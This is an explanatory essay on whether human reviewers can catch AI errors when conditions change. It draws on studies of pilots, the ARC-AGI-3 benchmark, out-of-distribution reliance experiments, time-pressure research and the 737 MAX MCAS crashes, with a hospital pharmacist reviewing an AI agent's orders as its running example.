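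The groups did not differ significantly in the control tests. This is encouraging, since varied practice could have made the pilots worse at routine tasks, but a comparison of two groups of ten can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. The researchers also changed predictability and variety together, so the experiment can't show which helped. It also doesn't settle whether trainers need to surprise pilots or put them under stress at all, a question Landman had raised earlier.

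The studies of pilots suggest that the hospital should vary the planted faults and have the pharmacist diagnose them herself. But none of the pilots reviewed a machine's proposal. An aircraft in trouble also shakes, tilts or slows, while a silent fault gives the pharmacist no such cue to rethink the situation.

### Whether human judgement has a range

The pilots' skills held up within a range of conditions and weakened outside it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that the same may be true of human values. Machine-learning systems tend to go wrong when inputs differ from their training data or are chosen to fool them, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. A powerful AI could put people in new situations faster than their moral thinking can keep up, and their moral judgments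 might then be essentially random, even if the AI sincerely tried to help. In *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (2018), he warns designers against assuming that humans are safe.

The pharmacist has to judge both facts and values, and she can get one right and the other wrong. She will eventually find out whether she was right about the insulin arriving. If there is enough for only one of two wards, she also has to decide which patients should go short. She may never have faced such a choice, and she can't learn from later delivery records whether she chose well. Dai's argument is most troubling for value judgements like this one, because nothing corrects them.

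People can use general reasoning as well as the cases they have seen. Recognition seems to work over a narrow range of situations and causal reasoning over a wider one, provided that the person has time for it and understands the main causes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how AI systems cope with new problems, makes the stronger claim that human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge. The examples of the auditors and the 747 pilots make this hard to accept without qualification.

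Others reply that a reviewer outside her range only needs to notice this and hold off. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then researchers at OpenAI, make a related argument about AI systems in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argue that in the long term, when people are uncertain or disagree, inaction is usually a safe fallback while they deliberate or gather more data. They acknowledge exceptions, such as a driver whose brakes have failed and who must immediately swerve one way or the other. Waiting can also be dangerous in a flood. A reviewer can safely hold an insulin order if the ward has a week's supply, but not if it has only enough for a day.

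Irving and Askell also propose measuring the quality of human judgement. In their experiments, people would judge debates in which humans play the part of the AI systems. The experiments would test how well people judge, whether that skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether training improves it. This is the right response to an argument like Dai's, which gives a reason to expect human judgement to fail somewhere but doesn't show where. However, the experiments, like planted faults, can cover only situations that somebody has thought of.

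Even if Dai is right, an unreviewed AI would not necessarily do better, because a system that learned from human judgements may go wrong in the same places as the people who made them. But his argument does rule out treating the reviewer as a standard that stays accurate while everything around her changes.

### Whether people adapt better than machines

The usual argument for a human reviewer is that people may handle new situations badly, but machines handle them worse. Kahneman and Klein made a version of this argument in 2009. They wrote that an algorithm needs a body of similar past cases and conditions unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete, so people had to supervise it and watch for changes in the environment.

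The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 makes this comparison fairly directly. It consists of 135 small computer games played on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, sees what changes, and has to work out what wins the level and how to do it. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols so that players need only basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and purposeful behaviour.

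The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of these games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level, not that everyone could. The foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the designers considered only games that met this threshold for the benchmark. Many games had six or more solvers, but the rule required only two. If exactly two in ten people can solve a game, someone chosen at random has a 20% chance of solving it, which matters where there is only one reviewer, such as in a hospital with one pharmacist on duty.

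The scoring measures efficiency as well as success. For each level that an AI completes, *ARC-AGI-3* gives the score as:

(human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. The human baseline is roughly the median among players who finished the level, so people who gave up don't affect it. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the best AI score was 0.37%. The April revision of the paper gives 0.50%.

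The AIs did not get those scores by solving every level slowly. The foundation stops an AI after five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes earns about 4% or more. In games with five levels, a system could score 0.5% by completing only the first level, at human pace, in four of the 55 test games. So in March 2026, people adapted to these games far better than any leading AI did.

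That lead lasted about six months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the July results, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results.

| When (2026) | AI system | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Standard | 0.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Standard | 30.2% |
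| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Provider's own | 99.9% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model has to decide which notes to carry from one move to the next. The provider's version also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they remember what they have done. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with similar settings. That figure may not be comparable with the official 7.8%, since the increase would be nearly fivefold and OpenAI said its scores tripled.

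The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the provider's harness is arguably fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. With the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of game. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public, and The Decoder notes that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, the model improved much less over its predecessor. When one game combined its rules in a less familiar way, the new model scored below the old one. Results were also uneven in an earlier experiment, where a harness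 built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Like the 747 pilots, these systems did best on problems similar to those they had prepared for.

The games are also easier to learn than most unfamiliar settings. Their rules never change, nothing happens while the player is thinking, and every action produces an immediate result. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment is perfectly regular and the feedback is quick, so players can get the practice they lack in minutes. ARC Prize says that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's result doesn't prove human-level general intelligence.

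Even with these reservations, novelty alone is no longer a good reason to expect a person to do better than a machine. Where the rules are fixed and trying things out is easy, the best systems now learn at least as efficiently as the typical successful player. The pharmacist may still have an advantage in the flood, but it would have to come from something more specific, such as knowing the wholesaler's manager or having seen the water on her way to work. Without that information, the agent could do worse than her even if it learns quickly.

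### Acting well and reviewing well

Acting well in a new environment and reviewing someone else's actions there are different skills. A player of ARC-AGI-3 learns the rules by making moves, including bad ones. The pharmacist has to judge a single proposed order before anything happens, and she can't send a trial order to the flooded warehouse to see whether it comes back. The benchmark therefore provides no hit rate or false-alarm rate for people or machines.

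Researchers could use the same games to measure both playing and reviewing. They could replace some of an AI's moves with bad ones, show people each move before it is made, and ask whether to block it. Comparing people who had already solved the game with people who had never played it would show how much skill at playing helps with reviewing. It might help less than expected, because the reviewer also has to follow the AI's plan. Astra's working notes include lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which even a person who has won the game might struggle to check.

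In other cases, reviewing is easier than acting. Kahneman and Klein mention a creativity test that asks for one word associated with three others. Few people quickly find the word that links "dive", "light" and "rocket", but nearly everyone who hears "sky" can see that it fits. Weaker chess players can appreciate a grandmaster's move when someone leads them through it. A pharmacist who could not have planned the hospital's emergency supply might still recognise a good plan, or spot a step that can't work.

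A reviewer has to carry out a check for it to help, and people often don't, even when the check is easy. The psychologist Shane Frederick asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. A single addition shows that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. About half the students at the most selective American universities got it wrong, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

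## Whether reviewers notice when an AI is outside what it was trained for

Few reviewers can check everything thoroughly, so they need to know which cases deserve the effort. Organisations that rely on human review under distribution shift assume that people will be most careful where the AI is least reliable. Their argument has four premises:

- the AI makes more errors on cases unlike its training data;
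- the person loses less accuracy than the AI on those cases, or knows something that the AI doesn't;
- the person can tell which cases they are;
- the person acts on this by checking, correcting or blocking the output.

The argument depends on all four, and moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose the pharmacist knows enough to recognise 80% of the agent's faulty orders during the flood, becomes suspicious of half of those, and follows up three quarters of her suspicions. She then catches 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 30% of the faulty orders.

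### How much accuracy people and AI systems lose

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared people with AI systems on three prediction tasks. The first two were predicting whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release and whether they would reoffend within two years. The AI was trained only on defendants aged at least 25 for the first task and at least 26 for the second, then tested on younger ones. The third task was predicting which of five professions a person had from their online biography. For this task, the AI was trained on biographies of at least 281 characters, then tested on shorter ones.

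The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the AI and for people who worked without any AI help.

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, out-of-distribution cases | AI, out-of-distribution cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

The AI lost between 7 and 14 percentage points on these tasks, more than people, who lost about 5 points on the young defendants and gained about 5 on the short biographies.

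The AI's accuracy fell as much as it did partly because the researchers looked for ways of dividing the data that would hurt it. When they divided the defendants by gender instead of age, accuracy differed by only about one point, so they dropped that option. Many differences between training data and real cases evidently have little effect on accuracy, so a reviewer who distrusts the AI whenever a case looks new will often do so without good reason.

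A person can lose less accuracy than the AI and still not be good at the task. On young defendants in the release task, people were right 55.9% of the time and the AI 55.0%, when guessing would have given 50%. A reviewer at that level can't correct many of the AI's mistakes unless she happens to be right on the cases where the AI is wrong.

How much human and AI judgements complement each other can change with the subject. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests this by fitting a formula that weights human and AI forecasts on every topic but one, then applying it to the omitted topic. The formula worked on some of the omitted topics with little or no loss. On one group of price questions, it did better than a formula fitted to those questions, perhaps because it was fitted to more data. But the paper concludes that the relationship can vary in ways that are hard to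 anticipate. A hospital that has worked out in ordinary weeks how to weigh the pharmacist's opinion against the agent's therefore can't assume that the same weighting is right in a flood.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

A person who is less accurate than a formula overall can still improve on it when she knows a decisive fact that it leaves out. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula's designers had good reason to leave out broken legs, which are so rare that past data would hardly show their effect. But a person doesn't need data to know that a broken leg would keep the professor at home.

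The flooded warehouse is a broken leg in this sense because it settles the matter regardless of the price, the quantity or the wholesaler's past record. An unfamiliar supplier may be a reason to look more closely, but plenty of sound orders go to unfamiliar suppliers.

People who can override a formula also do so without good reason. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on each of 1,000 evenings. On 10 of them he has a broken leg, and the formula is wrong. On the other 990 it is right 90% of the time. A reviewer spots all 10 broken legs, but she also overrules the formula on 50 other evenings for reasons she wrongly thinks are decisive. She corrects the 10 errors and, by luck, about 5 of the formula's ordinary mistakes, but she spoils about 45 correct predictions. She would come out ahead only if she made 12 or fewer of these unfounded overrides.

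Distribution shift changes this calculation by making real exceptions more common, just as a higher fault rate lowers the best response threshold. If the professor's leg were broken on 200 of the 1,000 evenings, the same 50 imagined exceptions would matter little compared with the 200 real ones.

Imagined exceptions are hard to resist because they come with sensible reasons. Before their main experiments, Liu and colleagues asked 15 students to think aloud while they made predictions with the AI's help. The AI treated a drug offence as a sign that a defendant would break the terms of release. One student considered drug offences minor and predicted the opposite. Another objected that the AI associated violent offences with keeping to the terms, which seemed the wrong way round. The researchers suggest that people may restrain themselves after a serious crime because another violation could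 have dire consequences. The second student's objection was reasonable, but it disputed a general pattern that the AI had found in thousands of cases and did not identify anything unusual about that defendant.

In the main experiments, some participants had a tool that let them change a defendant's details and see how the AI's prediction changed, but this did not solve the problem. In the release task, these participants more often named age and type of offence among the three features that had influenced them most, and less often named prior convictions, which were more closely related to the actual outcomes. When they disagreed with the AI, participants who had the tool while making their predictions were also wrong more often than those who had used it only in training, though this difference was not statistically significant.

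### Whether people rely on the AI less when it gets worse

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 online workers for each task and gave each person 10 familiar and 10 out-of-distribution cases. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction for every case. The others saw none for these cases, though most had studied some in training.

On familiar cases, people did worse than the AI alone in every condition of every task. The gap generally narrowed on out-of-distribution cases, though people still did significantly worse in profession detection. In the two tasks about defendants, they sometimes did slightly better than the AI, but the difference was never statistically significant. Some of the narrowing comes from the AI doing worse on these cases, which would have reduced its lead even if people had done nothing differently.

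How often people gave the same wrong answer as the AI is more informative. In the release task, they did so less often with young defendants than with older ones in all six conditions. In the reoffending task, this was true in only three conditions, and participants could see the AI's answer in only one of those. In profession detection, the rates did not differ significantly in any condition where people saw the AI's answer.

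In the release task, the fall doesn't show that people noticed the AI's mistakes, because it also occurred in the group that never saw any output from the AI, even in training. Those participants read the profiles in their own way, and with young defendants their mistakes coincided less with the AI's. That independence is valuable in a second opinion, but it is easy to lose. People who saw the AI's prediction for each young defendant repeated its errors more often than people who had no AI help. The pharmacist might keep more of her independence by writing down what she would order for a few critical medicines before she opens the agent's proposal.

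*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in an experiment from *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) relied more on the AI in out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, possibly because agreement and reliance are different. Liu and colleagues count any answer that matches the AI's prediction as agreement, even from someone who never saw the prediction, so agreement can fall without anyone relying on the AI less.

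Another difference, which Liu and colleagues mention, is that Chiang and Yin studied people who knew about the shift. Knowing that a case is unusual may make people rely on the AI less, but it may also make them feel less able to judge the case themselves, and so leave it to the AI. The second possibility fits the finding by Bogert, Schecter and Watson, listed in National Affairs' *Bias Training*, that people rely more on algorithms than on social influence as a task becomes more difficult.

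How often people agree with the AI may depend on how hard a case feels. Actual difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the young defendants were harder for people to judge too, yet agreement with the AI went down. A 22-year-old defendant's profile has the same seven entries as a 40-year-old's, so nothing about it feels harder. A two-line biography, however, obviously leaves things out. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turned to the AI on short biographies because there was too little text for a confident answer. If so, their lack of confidence was misplaced, since people working alone did better on the short biographies than on the long ones.

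On this account, people rely on an AI less when they think they understand the conditions and more when the conditions confuse them. During a flood, a pharmacist who had worked through one before would question the agent's orders, while a colleague from a dry region would defer to the agent just when it was least reliable. This is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to vary how far a case lies from the AI's training data separately from how hard the case feels to the person.

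### How people judge an AI without knowing its error rate

A reviewer in a new setting seldom knows how often the AI is wrong there. Its developers can tell her how well it did on their own tests, but *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that those results do not reflect how far she can trust it on data from an unknown distribution.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that without that information, people are influenced by how often a model agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. This is a reasonable rule as long as the AI's errors are spread evenly, but in the flood they aren't. The agent may order the right dressings, painkillers and gloves, and because the pharmacist knows these items well and agrees with the order, she may also trust the agent on the item it gets wrong.

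People do better when they can examine an AI's behaviour across many cases before it acts. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to play the part of moderators who had an AI for detecting abusive comments. The participants searched for keywords, checked how the AI handled comments containing them, and wrote rules for when to trust it, instead of reviewing comments one at a time. The AI could then act only on comments covered by a rule.

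With these rules, a larger share of the comments the AI flagged were really abusive, even when the AI had been trained on different data from the comments it had to judge. When the AI had learned from the same community's comments, using it with the rules also beat both the AI alone and the keyword filters that moderators commonly write by hand. The AI trained on different data did not beat those filters, even with the rules. People could find the areas where it was more trustworthy, but too few comments fell in those areas to make it worth using.

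The same researchers once let a version of their model report comments on a real Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised so many false alarms. The moderators could see for themselves that the model did not suit their forum, because its mistakes appeared in the reports. If the model had missed abusive comments, those comments would not have appeared in the reports, and the moderators might have taken much longer to object.

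A hospital could use the method by running the agent on past or imagined emergencies, then letting it order dressings without review but requiring review for refrigerated medicines. But such rules depend on conditions staying roughly as they were when people wrote them. For example, a rule to trust the agent when the supplier has confirmed stops working if the supplier's confirmations become unreliable.

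### Correcting by the right amount

A reviewer who knows that an AI is less reliable on some cases still has to treat those cases differently. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports three experiments on whether people do. Participants could adjust an AI's numerical predictions, some for cases like its training data (inliers) and others for cases unlike it (outliers), where larger adjustments were appropriate.

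People's adjustments were too similar across normal and unfamiliar situations. Suppose the agent normally orders 10 boxes of a medicine too few, and 60 too few when a flood affects that medicine. A pharmacist who adds 35 boxes either way ends up with 25 too many in normal conditions and 25 too few in the flood, even though her average correction is exactly right.

In the first experiment, participants with a mixture of cases were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only inliers or only outliers, so their typical miss was roughly two and a half times as large. People could evidently adapt their corrections when all the cases were unusual, but had trouble switching between kinds. A reviewer in a real emergency usually has a mixed queue. During the flood, some of the agent's orders, such as those for surgical gloves from a supplier on high ground,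 may be as good as ever.

The second experiment tested two labels shown to participants, a warning when the values describing a case were outliers and an endorsement when they were inliers. Warnings reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. A third experiment showed that the labels also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data, where a label is least obviously justified.

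This is some of the most encouraging evidence for human review under distribution shift, because the participants learned only which cases were which, and nothing more about the subject. But if the first experiment's figures applied to the second, people with mixed cases would still be about 25% to 40% further from the best prediction than people with uniform cases, even after the error was halved.

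The aid also has a serious limitation, because the software can label only the values it receives. The values in the order to the flooded wholesaler are all ordinary, so the software would classify the order as an inlier and endorse it. The endorsement means only that the order resembles the training data, but a busy pharmacist could easily take it to mean that the order is safe. The silent fault would then be harder to catch than with no label.

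### When more information makes people agree more

Showing reviewers more of how an AI reached its answer might help them tell when to doubt it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. An AI combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments behind it. The researchers also varied whether participants got an explanation in words.

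The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, which meant agreement was no sign that the advice was correct. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, and seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. The more detailed display led participants to accept correct advice more often, but there was no detectable increase in how often they correctly overrode wrong advice.

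The participants may have been reasoning sensibly. Outside the laboratory, two assessments that agree are usually more likely to be right, and nobody had told the participants that these cars were an exception. But distribution shift creates such exceptions, as when everything on the pharmacist's screen supports the order to the flooded wholesaler.

Reviewers' accuracy can rise simply because they accept more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task, a new display makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the AI's right answers and 10 points more of its wrong ones. If the AI is right 75% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 points. If a flood reduces the AI's accuracy to 40%, the same display lowers people's accuracy by 6 − 4 = 2 points. A hospital that tested the display only in an ordinary week would see the gain and miss the loss.

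Earlier studies found similar effects with other kinds of information. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found that people followed both correct and incorrect recommendations more often when they had information about a system's training data, design or performance. This is a reason to doubt that describing the training data will help reviewers recognise cases outside it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

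In a study by He and colleagues, training made people rely on an AI's advice less, but not more appropriately. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some first practised finding faults in the AI's advice and explanations on eight reviews, and learned after each one whether the advice had been correct. The researchers had made the AI wrong on half of the practice reviews, which gave these participants some grounds for distrust, but it was right on 80% of the later ones.

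In signal detection terms, these interventions seem to have raised or lowered people's response threshold without clearly improving their sensitivity. Practice at finding faults therefore does not replace knowing when conditions have changed. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. People would then no longer be falsely reassured when the assessments agree, but the experiment did not test whether this would also help them catch errors.

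### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

The most favourable evidence comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. To help them, a statistical tool gives each report a risk score calculated from the county's records about the family.

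For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of the tool's input data, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. The workers were not told. The researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers had been less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

They could do this because they had heard the caller describe what was happening to the child, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's records themselves. When a family with an alarming history got a low score, an experienced worker could see that the score did not fit the history, even without knowing that there was a fault.

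The comparison is limited because the researchers judged scores against the recalculated score, which is only another estimate, and not against what later happened to the child. More importantly, the families and their troubles were like those the workers had dealt with for years, and only the tool was receiving data unlike what its designers had intended. The result therefore supports human review in settings that are new to the AI but familiar to the reviewer. It doesn't show whether review works in settings that are new to both, such as a flood unlike any they have dealt with.

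The pharmacist is also in a worse position than the call workers, because she sees the order and the wholesaler's confirmation on the same screen and has no caller to listen to. To be in a similar position, she would need information that doesn't pass through the agent, such as a stock count from the wards and a phone call to someone who can see the wholesaler's yard.

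## What time pressure does to a review

The pharmacist might need twenty minutes to count the stock on the wards and phone someone who can see the wholesaler's yard. If she has one minute per order, she has to decide from what is on her screen, and she will probably read less of it.

### Why haste costs accuracy

Psychologists often model a quick decision as an accumulation of evidence. A person takes in one noisy clue after another and keeps a running balance until one option leads by a required amount, called the bound. A high bound makes her slow but accurate, because misleading clues have time to cancel out. A deadline forces her to lower the bound, and then two or three misleading clues in a row can decide the outcome.

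Suppose that each clue about a faulty order points to a fault with probability 0.6 and to a sound order with probability 0.4, and the other way round if the order is sound. With plenty of time, the pharmacist waits until one side leads by six clues, which takes about 25 clues on average. In a hurry, she settles for a lead of three, after about eight clues. She may also have a head start towards approval. Nearly every order she has seen was sound, so she begins as if two clues already favoured approving. For a bound *b* and a head start *h*, her hit rate is:

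H = (1 − r^(b − h)) / (1 − r^(2b)), where r = 0.4 / 0.6

The same formula with r = 0.6 / 0.4 gives her false-alarm rate.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, no head start | 92% | 8% |
| Unhurried, with head start | 81% | 3% |
| Hurried, no head start | 77% | 23% |
| Hurried, with head start | 37% | 5% |

The head start lowers her hit rate by 11 percentage points when she has time and by about 40 when she doesn't. It matters more when she is rushed because two clues take her two thirds of the way to a bound of three, but only a third of the way to a bound of six. In signal detection terms, haste alone lowers her sensitivity (d′) from 2.8 to 1.5 and leaves her threshold (c) at zero. With the head start, haste also raises her threshold from about 0.5 to 1.0, so she becomes worse at telling orders apart and more likely to approve them.

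The model assumes that the clues usually point the right way. The order to the flooded wholesaler looks just like a sound one, so she will block it only as often as she blocks sound orders. Without a head start, she blocks it 23% of the time when she is in a hurry and 8% when she studies the screen carefully. More time with the same misleading evidence makes her more likely to approve the faulty order, so the extra minutes help only if she spends them on the telephone.

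### Three kinds of time pressure

Studies of time pressure differ in what they restrict. Some limit how long a person can see the evidence, which caps what she can learn from it, however long she thinks afterwards. Others set a deadline for the answer, which lowers the bound, so she decides on less evidence. In many workplaces the pressure comes from a queue. No single case has a time limit, but every minute spent on one delays the rest. The pharmacist could then spend twenty minutes on a suspicious order if she is willing to keep twenty others waiting.

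Most experiments set a time limit for each case, but a shared time budget for a whole set of cases may hurt performance more. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite earlier work that found this even when the limit on each case was strict. They also point out that real identity checks often run on a shared budget.

### A shorter look at the evidence

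Their own experiment limited only the viewing time. The 129 participants saw pairs of unfamiliar faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then took as long as they liked to say whether both photographs showed the same person. Next they saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and gave a final answer, without seeing the faces again. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

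The paper gives the final accuracy for each viewing time. The unaided accuracy below follows from its averages.

| Viewing time | Correct before the system's verdict | Correct after it | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points when they worked alone, but by only about 2 points when they had the system's help. A manager who tracked only final accuracy might miss that people were contributing less of their own judgement and relying more on the system. Even with ten seconds, they did much worse than the system would have done alone.

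It is less clear whether haste also makes people accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by 44% of its initial level with 2 seconds of viewing time, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. The researchers had predicted this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate effect and can't rule out that there is one.

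An earlier experiment by the same team, with an easier set of faces, found no significant effect of time pressure on reliance, though the results leaned in the expected direction. The researchers suspect a ceiling effect, in which participants did so well on their own that the system had little to add under any conditions. Time pressure may therefore affect reviewers less when they find the task easy, which is seldom the case in an unfamiliar setting.

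People mostly kept answers they felt sure of. When the system was wrong, those who had been guessing switched to its answer in 33% of cases, compared with under 7% for those who had felt definite. This is less useful as a safeguard against haste, because people's confidence was much the same at all three viewing times. A pathology experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), also found that confidence hardly changed under time pressure, while average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on the researchers' scale. A hurried reviewer may therefore not notice that she is relying on the AI more than usual.

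### A deadline for the answer

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search an X-ray image of a bag for a gun or knife and answer. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could see how much of it each person had searched.

People who had 10 seconds to check a bag were right 90.4% of the time, and those who had 5 seconds were right 83.7% of the time. Most of the difference came from missed weapons, which rose by 9.4 points, while false alarms rose by 4.0. Sensitivity fell from 2.81 to 1.96, and people needed more evidence before they called a bag dangerous. The experiment's design contributed to this, because the researchers counted a missing answer as "no threat". An approval system has the same flaw if it releases an order that nobody has looked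 at in time.

The researchers explain the misses with a simple model of search. A person can stop looking once she finds a knife, but she has to look everywhere to be sure that a bag is safe. Time pressure therefore harms "safe" verdicts most. The same presumably applies to approvals, since the pharmacist needs only one good reason to block an order but has to rule out many faults before approving it. In the experiment, hurried participants searched faster but still covered less of the bags that contained no weapon.

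Participants under time pressure also relied more on habit. Seventy percent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and participants could learn which one. They found weapons in the other quarters just as often when they had 10 seconds, but did 4.8 points worse there when they had 5. This is a small effect from a laboratory task, but it suggests that hurrying reviewers most reduces their ability to catch faults in places where faults are rare, which is where unfamiliar faults will appear.

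An automated aid did not make up for the lack of time. It labelled each bag as dangerous or safe and was right 85% of the time, with far more false alarms than misses. People were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. The researchers found no sign that people relied on the aid more when hurried. Some earlier studies, which used tighter time limits, did find this. Since the participants were more accurate than the aid, ignoring it was sensible.

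The aids in these two experiments therefore had opposite effects. The face-recognition system was far more accurate than its users, so it offset most of the harm from rushing. The luggage aid was slightly less accurate than its users and worsened their performance. A hospital that expects its agent to compensate for hurried reviewers assumes the agent is more accurate than they are, which may no longer be true under distribution shift.

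Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested how a deadline affects people advised by an AI that is right only half the time. They asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with the AI's advice. Each correct answer earned a bonus, but in one condition only if it came within 30 seconds. Accuracy fell slightly under the deadline. When the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, people under time pressure were significantly less likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice or to keep a right answer after bad advice.

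Participants in this study hurried more than they had to. They took about 30 seconds per review without a deadline, but only about 20 with a 30-second limit. Some reviews must have needed more than 30 seconds, since 30 was only the average, but that doesn't explain why people left ten seconds unused on a typical one. Seeing a timer count down may have rushed them. A hospital that wants a decision by noon might do better to tell the pharmacist how long she can safely take than to put a clock on her screen.

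### Four seconds to save an aircraft

The hurried volunteers in these experiments knew what they were looking for, but most Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not know that the system they would have to override existed. MCAS, which was conventional software with no machine learning, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was dangerously high. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS shortly after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

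Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would readily recognise the failure, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow a procedure they knew by heart, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

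Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a failure within about four seconds, taking one second to recognise it and three more to react, according to ThePrint, a news site. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes that this followed accepted standards of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. But Boeing had evidence against the assumption. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the failure in a simulator, and had called the condition "catastrophic". On the day before the first crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft took three minutes and 40 seconds to halt MCAS, according to ThePrint.

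The NTSB mainly criticised how Boeing tested the assumption. In the simulator, Boeing reproduced the movement of the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS adjusts, without the sensor fault that would cause it. In flight, that fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, none of which Boeing's tests included. On all three flights, the crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can overload people mentally and narrow their attention.

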